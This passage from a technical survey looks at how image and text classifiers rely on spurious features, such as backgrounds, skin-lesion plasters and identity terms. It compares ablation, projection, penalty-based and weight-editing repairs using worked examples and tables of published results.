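| 8 | 22.4% | 24.9% | 80.6% | 82.8% |
| 9 | 22.7% | 22.7% | 78.9% | 86.7% |
| 10 | 22.4% | 22.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
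| 11 | 22.4% | 23.8% | 80.6% | 83.3% |

Under the strict rule, the Waterbirds gains are tiny, and seven of the twelve layers show none. The relaxed rule does better, with a gain of 14 points at layer 5. At that layer, the model classifies about 91 more images correctly in the worst group and about 73 more overall, so the number correct in the other groups combined falls by only about 18.

Joseph and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are easier to separate in earlier layers, before the model mixes them with other information, and local features such as hair in later ones. The relaxed results fit this, peaking at layer 5 for Waterbirds and layer 9 for CelebA, but two datasets are limited evidence. Random SAE features had almost no effect. Ablating ordinary neurons had no effect on Waterbirds and raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to at most 80.6%.

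The selection rule may explain some of the weak Waterbirds results. The starting accuracy of 22.43% equals 144 out of 642, so the worst group consists of waterbirds, almost certainly those on land. But the paper defines the attribute as a water background, so the rule flags features that are more active on water. Removing those features should do little to help classify waterbirds on land. If the researchers applied the rule as written, flagging land features might have worked better.

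### Labels and descriptions each method needs

| Method | Text or judgement | Labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues | General descriptions, and a person to judge the heads | None |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Short lists of words for places and birds | None |
| Yeo and colleagues | Differences between the classes, for the strengthening step | Bird and background |
| Joseph and colleagues | None | Background to flag features, bird and background to set the threshold |

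Yeo and colleagues also replaced the background labels with CLIP's predictions. Worst-group accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly for the two larger models, but fell from 73.3% to 61.8% for ViT-B. They report that 20% of the labels can be enough to find the best heads, though ViT-B needed more.

Other work reduces the human effort further. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) breaks CLIP's final image vector into concepts and matches each one with phrases such as "a gull with a forest background". If a concept's best matches share a background but name different birds, the method treats it as spurious and removes it. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need images. It splits each head's weight matrix into 64 directions, describes each direction in words, and suppresses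 the unwanted ones, which removes part of a head and keeps the rest.

All of these methods require knowing beforehand that the background is the problem. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) automatically searches for heads in any layer that harm performance, and reports that ablating even one can improve it. This method doesn't require naming a spurious feature, but better performance after removing a head doesn't show that the head represented one.

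### A head that attends to text on X-rays

Finding a head that responds to a suspicious feature doesn't guarantee that ablating it will change anything. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched a vision transformer for heads that concentrate on a single patch. On 62% of 200 chest X-rays, one head attended mainly to the top left corner, where hospitals often print text. When the researchers painted over that corner with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in the affected images and didn't change in the rest.

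They then ablated the head in a version of the model trained to diagnose chest X-rays. Predictions changed for 4.9% of the images where the head attended to the corner and 5.2% of the others. When they ablated two more heads, these figures rose to 9.8% and 11.7%, so the effect still wasn't specific to the first group.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the model stores the text information in many places, so removing three heads leaves enough of it intact. The results would fit equally well if the classifier hardly used the text. Attention shows where a head gets its information but doesn't measure how much that information affects the output. The two extra heads are also weak candidates because their attention was no more concentrated than that of many ordinary heads.

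The painted-over images could help decide between the two explanations. The researchers used them to measure attention, but it would be more useful to check whether the diagnosis changes when the text is painted over. If it does, the classifier uses the text and the ablation missed the parts responsible. Otherwise, there may be no shortcut to remove.

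## Rulers, plasters and other artefacts in medical images

Photographs of skin lesions often contain things that doctors put there, such as rulers, ink marks and coloured plasters. In ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 such photographs in eight diagnostic classes, the plasters appear only beside ordinary moles. A classifier that treats a plaster as evidence of a harmless mole will do well on this collection, but it may miss a melanoma with a plaster next to it.

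In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) detected several of these artefacts, repaired the models and retested them. They used three image networks (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0) and two datasets, ISIC 2019 and a set of 12,611 hand X-rays sorted into five age bands.

### One pass through the loop

1. **Find the artefact.** One way is to cluster relevance maps, as in the horse study, but using scores for internal activations instead of pixels. The other is concept relevance propagation, which shows the images where each internal channel contributed most to the prediction, and which part of the image was responsible. A person then looks for anything suspicious.
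2. **Label examples.** The images in a suspicious cluster, or the top images for a suspicious channel, become the labelled examples of the artefact.
3. **Fit a concept direction.** As in TCAV, the direction comes from the weights of a linear classifier that detects the artefact in the activations. Running layer-wise relevance propagation back from this classifier to the pixels also locates the artefact, so the researchers can cut it out.
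4. **Correct the model.**
5. **Measure again.** The researchers paste the cut-out artefacts onto other test images and compare accuracy on these with accuracy on the originals. If they find another artefact, the loop starts again.

Many of the hand X-rays contain a lead letter "L" that marks the left side. The images are scaled so that all the hands are a similar size, which makes the letter look larger beside a young child's hand. A network can therefore estimate age from the size of the letter. Concept relevance propagation exposed this shortcut, but clustering produced no group for it.

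For the correction step, Pahde and colleagues compared four methods. Two belong to a framework called class artifact compensation (ClArC). Projective ClArC is a form of ablation. With $v$ for the artefact's direction, scaled to length one, it replaces each activation vector $a$ with

$$\tilde a = a - (\langle a, v\rangle - c)\,v$$

where $c$ is the average of $\langle a, v\rangle$ over images without the artefact. This is the formula from the hiring study, with the clean average in place of the midpoint. Augmentive ClArC does the opposite during fine-tuning. It adds the artefact's direction to every image's activations, so that the artefact no longer helps to predict the label.

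The other two methods add a penalty to the training loss. "Right for the right reasons" (RRR) penalises the gradient at the artefact's pixels. CDEP penalises the artefact's contribution to the output, which it computes with a different attribution method. Fine-tuning changed only the networks' last layers.

### Accuracy before and after

Each cell below gives accuracy on the original test images, followed by accuracy with a plaster pasted in.

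| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.1% / 71.5% | 83.3% / 76.8% | 85.4% / 80.1% |
| Projective ClArC | 80.3% / 73.0% | 82.5% / 75.9% | 85.5% / 80.4% |
| Augmentive ClArC | 78.4% / 73.1% | 81.1% / 76.2% | 84.9% / 80.1% |
| RRR | 78.0% / 74.4% | 83.4% / 77.1% | 84.6% / 80.1% |
| CDEP | 80.2% / 72.3% | 81.5% / 77.5% | not tested |

The gains are small. The largest, 2.9 points for RRR on VGG-16, came with a loss of 2.1 points on the original images. With only about 2,500 test images, differences of a point or less mean little. Even a model that ignored plasters completely might score lower on the images with pasted plasters than on the originals, because a plaster can cover part of the lesion.

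The researchers also tested a stronger shortcut, which gave the methods more to correct. They added the words "Clever Hans" to 10% of the melanoma photographs and trained new networks. The second figure in each cell is now accuracy when every test image contains the text.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.9% / 19.1% | 89.5% / 35.6% | 90.8% / 30.2% |
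| Projective ClArC | 85.4% / 19.1% | 89.1% / 34.4% | 90.5% / 29.8% |
| Augmentive ClArC | 88.9% / 21.0% | 88.9% / 45.3% | 87.3% / 79.4% |
| RRR | 85.4% / 32.4% | 84.8% / 75.7% | 89.8% / 65.9% |
| CDEP | 86.9% / 18.9% | 87.9% / 59.4% | not tested |

Projection had no useful effect on any of the three networks. The methods that changed the weights did much better on ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. Pahde and colleagues suspect that the text was too strong a signal for VGG-16, and that retraining its last layers wasn't enough for it to learn another way to classify the images.

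The attribution scores did not reliably indicate whether a repair had worked. On VGG-16, RRR reduced the text's share of attribution from 76.3% to 12.0%, yet the network still misclassified two thirds of the images with text. On EfficientNet-B0, augmentive ClArC raised accuracy on images with text by 49 points, even though the text's share rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. RRR trains the network to have low gradients on the artefact, so a low score afterwards is weak evidence that the network has stopped using it.

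The researchers also ran the loop three times on VGG-16, using RRR against ink marks, then plasters, then rulers. They kept the earlier penalties so the network wouldn't relearn an artefact. Accuracy on images with pasted artefacts rose from 71.8% to 72.4% for ink marks, from 71.5% to 74.5% for plasters and from 68.7% to 71.8% for rulers. Accuracy on the original images hardly changed, going from 80.1% to 79.9%.

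In one experiment on the hand X-rays, projecting out a planted text on VGG-16 did more harm than good. It raised accuracy on images with the text from 13.6% to 25.0%, but lowered accuracy on the original images from 80.3% to 58.8%.

### When the artefact's direction carries the diagnosis

Projection can do this kind of damage if the fitted direction also carries some of the core feature, the trap that Deng and colleagues described. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $a_1$ for how malignant the lesion looks and $a_2$ for the plaster. The classifier computes

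$$f = a_1 - a_2 - 3.7$$

and a positive output means "malignant". In the training photographs, half of the lesions without a plaster are malignant, with activation (6, 0), and half are benign, with activation (0, 0). All the lesions with a plaster are benign, with activation (0, 4).

The average activation is (0, 4) with a plaster and (3, 0) without one. The difference is (−3, 4), which gives $v = (-0.6, 0.8)$ when scaled to unit length. The plaster itself changes only the second number. The first is −0.6 because none of the lesions with plasters are malignant.

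The clean average along $v$ is $c = -0.6 \times 3 = -1.8$. A malignant lesion without a plaster has $\langle a, v\rangle = -3.6$, so projection adds $1.8v$ and moves it from (6, 0) to (4.92, 1.44). Its output falls from 2.3 to −0.22, and the classifier now classifies it as benign.

| Lesion | Activation | Output before | After projecting out (0, 1) | After projecting out (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
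| Malignant, no plaster | (6, 0) | 2.3 | 2.3 | −0.22 |
| Malignant, plaster | (6, 4) | −1.7 | 2.3 | 0.26 |
| Benign, no plaster | (0, 0) | −3.7 | −3.7 | −1.18 |
| Benign, plaster | (0, 4) | −7.7 | −3.7 | −0.70 |

Projection with the exact direction, (0, 1), corrects the one mistake without creating another. Using the fitted direction also corrects it but creates a new mistake that affects every melanoma without a plaster, a side effect researchers call collateral damage.

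In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested how precise such directions are in real networks. They pasted artefacts onto clean skin photographs and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting change in activations and the fitted direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). For plasters on ResNet-18, the similarity was only 0.17 when they fitted the direction to existing photographs, and 0.41 when they fitted it to matched pairs with and without a pasted plaster. Noise in individual pairs accounts for some of the shortfall from 1.

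Those figures are for directions based on how the activations vary with the artefact, much like the difference of averages in the example. Directions taken from the weights of a linear classifier did worse, at 0.16 and 0.22. Such a classifier can put weight on suppressors, like age in the blood pressure example.

Projection also assumes that clean images all have about the same value along the artefact's direction, but their values varied considerably. For example, photographs with pale skin or white patches had high values along the direction for light reflections, and these features may matter to the diagnosis.

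### Correcting only when a condition is met

Bareeva and colleagues' remedy, reactive correction, applies the projection only to images that seem to need it. They tested two conditions. The class condition applies the projection only if the network's uncorrected prediction is a class associated with the artefact, such as ordinary moles for plasters. The artefact condition applies it only if a linear classifier detects the artefact in the activations. In the worked example, with a perfect plaster detector, the melanoma without a plaster would stay at 2.3 and the one with a plaster would rise to 0.26, so all four diagnoses would be correct.

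The researchers corrected skin-lesion networks for plasters, ink marks and light reflections together. Each cell shows accuracy on clean images, then on test images that all have a pasted reflection.

| Correction | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% / 50.1% | 79.5% / 20.1% | 85.3% / 57.9% |
| Projection on every image | 61.0% / 45.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 51.5% / 51.7% |
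| Class condition | 83.3% / 59.5% | 78.2% / 47.7% | 78.6% / 65.7% |
| Artefact condition | 83.0% / 46.2% | 79.2% / 27.6% | 83.5% / 59.8% |
| Both conditions | 83.0% / 50.3% | 79.2% / 27.4% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

Projecting every image lowered clean accuracy by 16 to 34 points, and requiring both conditions avoided nearly all of that loss. But a correction that does nothing also preserves clean accuracy, so the second figure in each cell matters just as much. Requiring both conditions improved accuracy on images with reflections by only 0.2 to 7.3 points. Requiring the class condition alone improved it by 8 to 28 points, but lowered clean accuracy by 7 points on EfficientNet-B0.

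On VGG-16, the artefact condition recovered far less than projecting every image (27.6% against 56.8%). Bareeva and colleagues attribute this to artefacts that the detectors miss. The VGG-16 reflection detector was right on 93.4% of held-out examples, but those were real reflections, and it may miss more of the pasted ones. Projecting every image also removes the directions for plasters and ink marks, which may have helped.

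The condition can work very well when the artefact is distinctive. In a test with computer-generated birds, the researchers trained ResNet-18 to give the wrong label whenever an image contained a green box. Projecting every image lowered clean accuracy from 98.8% to 40.1%. Projecting only images that met the artefact condition kept clean accuracy at 97.6% and raised accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 97.0%.

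A more precise direction would reduce the damage at its source. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, fit the directions of many concepts together and add the penalty

$$\|CC^\top - I\|^2$$

where each row of $C$ is one concept's direction and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero if all the directions have length one and are at right angles to one another. They planted a timestamp in 40% of face photographs with blond hair and 0.5% of the others, along with a white box that often accompanied the timestamp. Projecting out the ordinary timestamp direction helped a little on images with timestamps but clearly lowered clean accuracy. With the adjusted direction, the network did well on both. The method needs labels for the other concepts too (the researchers used 42 in all), and it can only protect concepts on that list.

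### Tests on four kinds of medical data

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) extended the loop from skin photographs to gut endoscopy images, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs), and reduced the labelling work. Once a rough direction exists, the method ranks all images by their value along it. A person checks the highest-ranked images and corrects their labels, and the method fits the direction again. Some of those images contained rulers or pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed. In VGG-16, the choice of layer affected how well a direction separated X-rays with pacemakers from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.70 for an early layer and 0.98 for a later one.

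The study includes a further method, right-reason ClArC, which penalises the output's sensitivity along the artefact's direction during fine-tuning. With $f$ for the part of the network after the chosen layer, the penalty is

$$(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v)^2$$

It needs only one label per image, whereas RRR needs a mask of the artefact's pixels. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy on clean test images, then its accuracy with the planted artefact on every image.

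| Method | Skin, black circle | Gut, timestamp | Chest X-ray, added brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85% / 25% | 97% / 67% | 83% / 53% |
| Projection on every image | 42% / 58% | 78% / 88% | 77% / 78% |
| Reactive projection | 84% / 59% | 97% / 89% | 83% / 78% |
| Right-reason ClArC | 82% / 64% | 96% / 95% | 83% / 82% |
| RRR | 82% / 73% | 97% / 96% | not applicable |

Applying projection to every skin photograph halved accuracy on clean images. The reactive version avoided this drop and repaired just as much. Both penalties repaired more than either form of projection. Pahde and colleagues explain that editing a trained network can remove a bad strategy but doesn't let the network learn a better one. There is no RRR result for brightness because the brightness change covers the whole image, leaving no region to mask.

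The ranking of the penalties depends on the network. On ResNet-50, right-reason ClArC reached 76% on skin photographs with the black circle, against 51% for RRR and 60% for reactive projection. Delzer and Bender also report that right-reason ClArC generally does better than the projective and augmentive versions. They warn that a network that keeps training after projection may move the artefact to a new direction, which undoes the suppression.

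Projection sometimes helps. On the ECGs, the researchers added constant noise to one lead in half of the recordings that showed a thickened heart muscle. When every test recording had this noise, the network wrongly reported the condition in 43% of the patients without it. Projection reduced that to 2%, and accuracy on clean recordings stayed at 96%.

The least successful repairs were on a vision transformer. A linear classifier could detect the black circle in its last layer with an AUROC of 0.97, and right-reason ClArC reduced the output's measured sensitivity along the artefact's direction to zero. Yet accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%, so the network evidently used the circle in a way this direction didn't represent. RRR, which works on pixels and so doesn't need the right direction, raised accuracy on these images to 59% but lowered accuracy on clean images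 from 81% to 77%.

### Penalties that cover more than one point

RRR has a weakness that also follows from how gradients work. Its loss is

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda\,\|m \odot \nabla_x f(x)\|^2$$

where the mask $m$ is 1 on the artefact's pixels and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from the first section slopes below $x = 1$ but is flat at $x = 2$, so the penalty at $x = 2$ is zero. A network can satisfy RRR in the same way, by being flat around each training image and still responding when the plaster disappears.

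Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient anywhere near the image:

$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \|m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi)\|$$

Here $\xi$ is a change to the masked pixels of size at most $\epsilon$. In the one-variable example, any $\epsilon$ above 1 would reach the sloping part and reveal the dependence. If the largest gradient within this range is $\delta$, such a change to the artefact can alter the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$.

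Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the researchers tried three approximations. One takes the largest value among random changes, and another searches step by step for a bad change, so both can underestimate the maximum. The third computes a guaranteed upper bound, which is usually too high.

On skin-lesion photographs from ISIC, the results were as follows. The average gives each group equal weight.

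| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| RRR | 72.5% | 63.0% |
| RRR with smoothed gradients | 86.2% | 64.6% |
| Best earlier method | 83.3% | 70.9% |
| Robust penalty, random changes | 87.3% | 78.2% |
| Robust penalty, search | 85.7% | 66.7% |
| Robust penalty, upper bound | 85.4% | 71.5% |

RRR raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points but lowered average accuracy by nearly 10. Ghitu and colleagues found that it made the network less sensitive to the lesion as well as to the artefact. The version with random changes raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points and average accuracy by 5. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between runs was 4.5 points for this version and 9.2 for the upper bound, so the upper bound has no clear advantage over the best earlier method here.

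These figures can't be compared directly with the projection results above, which come from different networks and tests. A penalty requires training and masks, whereas projection requires neither. Masks may be less of an obstacle than they seem, because Ghitu and colleagues report that masks for a fifth of the training images can be enough, and the loop can also generate them automatically. In the 2025 medical study, RRR with computed masks raised VGG-16's accuracy on skin photographs with the black circle to 73%, the same as with exact masks. On ResNet-50, it reached only 43%, compared with 51% with exact masks.

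### Editing one layer's weights

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, change a few weights instead of blocking a direction or retraining the network. Their method starts from a pair of images, one with the artefact and one with the artefact painted out. At a given layer, let $k$ be the input that the artefact produces. The edit changes the layer's weights $W$ so that $k$ leads to the output that the clean image would have produced:

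$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top$$

The method solves for the vector $\Lambda$, and $C$ summarises the inputs the layer normally receives. For any other input $q$, the layer's output changes by $\Lambda$ times $k^\top C^{-1} q$. That factor is close to zero if $q$ has little in common with $k$, so most of what the layer has learned stays intact.

The method uses attribution to choose which layer to edit. Integrated gradients, with the artefact image as the baseline and the clean image as the input, divide the change in prediction among the features of each layer. The total is the same for every layer, so it can't be used to choose between them. Instead, the method combines each layer's scores with the direction in which an edit would change its weights, and picks the layer with the largest result. It repeats this until the two images get nearly the same prediction or overall accuracy has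 fallen too far.

The researchers tested the method on ISIC photographs in which some benign lesions have coloured patches beside them. In the training examples, they manually covered each patch with skin from elsewhere in the picture. The last two columns give accuracy on benign lesions.

| Method | Cleaned examples | Overall | Without patches | With patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | 79.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
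| Fine-tuning | 20 | 80.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| Augmentive ClArC | 20 | 79.5% | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Editing the last layer | 10 | 79.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| Editing the layer chosen by attribution | 10 | 80.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% |

The edit used ten cleaned examples and reduced the gap between lesions with and without patches from 26 points to 1.5. Editing the last layer instead left a gap of 4.5 points, so choosing the layer by attribution accounts for 3 points of the improvement.

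Yang and colleagues also compared their edit with projection on ordinary photographs, after planting a pattern in one class. Projection lowered clean accuracy for that class from 94.4% to 16.9% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and from 81.3% to 8.3% on ImageNet. The edit left it almost unchanged on both. This is another clear case of collateral damage, but they applied projection to every image. The reactive version would probably have done much less harm.

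On the skin lesions, the gap closed almost entirely because accuracy fell on benign lesions with patches, where the shortcut had been giving the right answer. Accuracy on benign lesions without patches didn't improve, and overall accuracy rose by only one point. For a clinic, it matters more whether the edited network would recognise a melanoma beside a patch. The patches in this dataset appear beside benign lesions, so testing this would require pasting them onto photographs of melanomas, as Pahde and colleagues did with plasters in 2023.

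## Earrings, identity terms and the cost of removing a known spurious feature

Some of the repairs to medical classifiers lost accuracy because projection removed part of the diagnosis along with the artefact. Avoiding that kind of damage is not always enough. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, study a spurious feature that adds nothing to the core features and that they can remove without touching them. Removing it can still make the model less accurate. They distinguish three causes of such a loss:

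- **Weak core features.** If the core features are noisy or incomplete, even the best possible classifier needs the spurious one. Grass is useful evidence when fog hides most of the cow.
- **Corrupted core features.** The removal takes some of the core feature with it, as projection did in the plaster example.
- **A changed preference among solutions.** When data are scarce, many sets of weights fit the training examples perfectly, and training picks a simple one. Which one counts as simplest depends on the features available.

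Earlier work had identified the first two, so Khani and Liang set up their theory to exclude both.

### A model with one training example

In their smallest example, the target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are core features, and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. There is no noise, so $s$ isn't a suppressor. The only training example is $z = (1, 0)$, with $s = 1$ and $y = 2$, which gives no information about the effect of $z_2$.

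Khani and Liang assume that training finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to do in linear models. Without $s$, that fit has weights of 2 and 0, and the sum is 4. With $s$, the model can put a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, which lowers the sum to 2. Its prediction is then

$$z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

so using $s$ gives $z_2$ an effective weight of $\alpha$, although $z_2$ was zero in training. The table shows squared errors for $\alpha = 1.5$.

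| Model | Weights on $z_1$, $z_2$, $s$ | Training example (1, 0) | Test point (0, 1) | Test point (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With $s$ | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Retrained without $s$ | 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| $s$ set to zero, no retraining | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Ablation without retraining does the most harm. The fitted model used both $z_1$ and $s$, so setting $s$ to zero makes it predict 1 instead of 2 even on the training example. Retraining fixes this by doubling the weight on $z_1$, but it can't correct the weight on $z_2$, because the training data contain no information about it.

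The model with $s$ did well here because $\alpha = 1.5$ happens to be close to the true weight of 2. Removing $s$ raises the error for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 4 and lowers it outside that range. For example, with $\alpha = -1$, the error at (0, 1) is 9 with $s$ and 4 without it. The model with $s$ also relies on the link between $s$ and the core features. If $\alpha$ is 1.5 but something changes $s$ from 1.5 to −1.5 at that test point, the error rises from 0.25 to 12.25.

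### When removal hurts

The general result has the same form. Let $r_s$ and $r_y$ be the parts of the spurious feature and the target that come from directions missing from the training data, and let $w$ be the model's weight on $s$. Then

$$\text{error with } s - \text{error without } s = w^2\,\mathbb{E}[r_s^2] - 2w\,\mathbb{E}[r_s r_y]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test data. At the test point (0, 1), $r_s = 1.5$, $r_y = 2$ and $w = 1$, so the difference is 2.25 − 6 = −3.75, which matches the table.

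Removing the spurious feature hurts if it correlates with the target in the same direction in the unseen part of the data as in the seen part, unless the model's weight on it is more than twice the ideal weight for the unseen part. If the correlation reverses, removal helps.

Groups can therefore fare differently. In another of Khani and Liang's examples, the target is $2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$, the spurious feature is $z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, and the training example is (1, 0, 0). The model with $s$ behaves as if its weights were 2, 2 and −2, while the model without it has weights of 2, 0 and 0. At (0, 1, 0), removing $s$ raises the squared error from 0 to 4. At (0, 0, 1), it lowers the error from 16 to 4. (One sentence in the paper has these two cases the wrong way round.)

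### Why balanced data are no guarantee

A common remedy for shortcuts is to collect training data in which the spurious feature carries no information about the label. Khani and Liang prove that removing the feature may or may not help in this case, even if the test data are balanced too. In their example, the target is $y = z_1 + z_3$, the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + z_2 - z_3 - z_4$, and the two training examples are $z$ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The targets are 1 and 0, but $s$ is 1 for both, so it carries no information about the target. The model that fits both examples with the smallest weights still gives $s$ a weight of 1/3.

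The top two test points below come from the paper. The bottom two have the same targets and value of $s$ but give the opposite result.

| Test point | $s$ | Target | Prediction with $s$ | Prediction without $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| (0, −2, 1, −4) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model does better without $s$ on the top pair, but on the bottom pair removing $s$ takes it from no errors to one. Counting how often the spurious feature occurs with each label can't distinguish the two cases, because the difference is in the core features. A balanced test set is still a good way to measure a repair, since comparing accuracy before and after the removal shows the actual effect.

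### Lipstick, digits and toxic comments

Khani and Liang then trained small non-linear networks. On the CelebA face photographs, the networks predicted whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was a label for earrings, which one version of the network received as an extra input. Khani and Liang used 1,000 labelled photographs and averaged the results over 50 runs.

| Group | Share of photographs | With earrings label | Retrained without it | After self-training |
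|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the label lowered overall accuracy by one point but raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points. The overall loss depends on the relative sizes of the four groups. If they were equal, accuracy would rise from 73.3% to 77.6%, so the removal is a success on a balanced set. The researchers removed only the label, so the earrings were still visible in the photographs, which may be why the retrained network still did badly on people who wore only earrings.

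A test with handwritten digits is closer to the theory, because the core feature is enough to determine the label. The network had to name the left digit of a pair, and the spurious feature was the label of the right digit, which matched the left digit 90% of the time. Removing the spurious feature lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching pairs and rose from 53.4% to 64.1% on the others. The gap between the networks with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew, as expected if scarce data are the cause.

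The third dataset was Wikipedia comments that people had rated as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious features were 17 identity terms, such as "gay", "black" and "straight", which the researchers replaced with a neutral token before training. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. The largest gap in accuracy between identity terms shrank from 70.1 points to 28.4 among toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 among non-toxic comments.

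Comments with the word "gay" changed the most. Accuracy rose by 19 points on the non-toxic ones and fell by 40 on the toxic ones. The classifier had apparently been catching much of the abuse by reacting to the word, so after the word was removed it flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more abuse. A moderator might reasonably reject that trade-off, even though the gaps between groups became smaller.

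Scarce data can't be the whole explanation here. Khani and Liang found comments whose toxicity depends on which identity term they contain, so the term is partly a core feature. They also found biased labels, such as a toxic rating for a comment that just called a user gay. A classifier that ignores identity terms will rate such a comment non-toxic, which counts as an error on the test.

### Self-training on unlabelled data

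Khani and Liang's repair keeps what the model learned with the spurious feature but stops it from reading that feature. It uses robust self-training, a method that others had developed to protect models against small malicious changes to their inputs:

1. Train a model with the spurious feature on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large amount of unlabelled data.
3. Train a new model without the spurious feature on both sets.

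In the one-example case with $\alpha = 1.5$, suppose there is an unlabelled point (0, 1) with $s = 1.5$, which the original model labels 1.5. The new model must output 2 at (1, 0) and 1.5 at (0, 1), so its weights are 2 and 1.5. It makes the same predictions as the original model, but altering $s$ does not change them.

With 50,000 unlabelled examples, self-training recovered all of the overall accuracy lost on the digits and 0.7 of the percentage point lost on CelebA. On the toxic comments, it recovered about half of the loss, raising accuracy from 89.0% to 89.6%.

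The new model can also repeat the old one's mistakes. For digit pairs that didn't match, accuracy was 64.1% after plain removal but only 56.7% after self-training. In the linear theory, the new model learns to reconstruct $s$ from the core features, so it would copy the old model's use of $s$ whether that use helped or hurt. This mostly didn't happen on CelebA, where accuracy for people with only earrings stayed at 58.7%. Self-training therefore makes most sense when the later data will resemble the unlabelled data and the main worry is that $s$ might be missing or wrong.

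### Penalties that favour the shortcut

Adding a general penalty on large weights, as an alternative to removing a spurious feature, can make a model rely on the shortcut that the penalty was meant to discourage. Suppose that the target equals the core feature, the spurious feature has a correlation of 0.9 with it, and both have a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one. If 0.1 times the sum of squared weights is added to the loss, the best weights become 0.725 and 0.225, because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large one.

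Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a more general version for linear regression. Given enough training data, the penalty that minimises error on similar test data lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and increases with the penalty. Tuning the penalty on held-out data from the same source therefore tends to keep the shortcut. They also show that a certain kind of very wide network behaves like linear regression with a penalty, even if nobody adds one.

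Removing a spurious feature can be the better choice. On artificial data in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), very large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, while the best small model had 28.5%. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, a large model did best instead.

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested penalties intended to reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. Their models have three kinds of input: known concepts, which experts have labelled as causes of the target; unknown concepts, which are causes that nobody has labelled; and shortcuts. Nobody can tell unknown concepts from shortcuts in advance, so the penalties apply to both. L1 penalises the absolute values of the weights, L2 penalises their squares, and EYE (expert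 yielded estimates) combines the two to favour the known concepts.

All three worked in a linear model when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts. They failed when it was correlated with unknown ones. One of the experiments shows why:

$$Y = 4C_1 - 0.5C_2 + U_1 + 2U_2, \qquad S = -0.5C_2 + U_1 + 2U_2$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are known concepts, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are unknown ones, and $S$ is the shortcut. Substituting gives $Y = 4C_1 + S$, so a model can fit the training data perfectly without either unknown concept. The absolute weights that L1 penalises then add up to 1 instead of 3. L1 duly moved the weight to the shortcut and suppressed the causes. (The researchers rescaled the inputs, which changes these numbers but not the preference.)

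Another experiment varied the correlation between the shortcut and one unknown concept. The table shows the mean squared error on test data in which the shortcut is random.

| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
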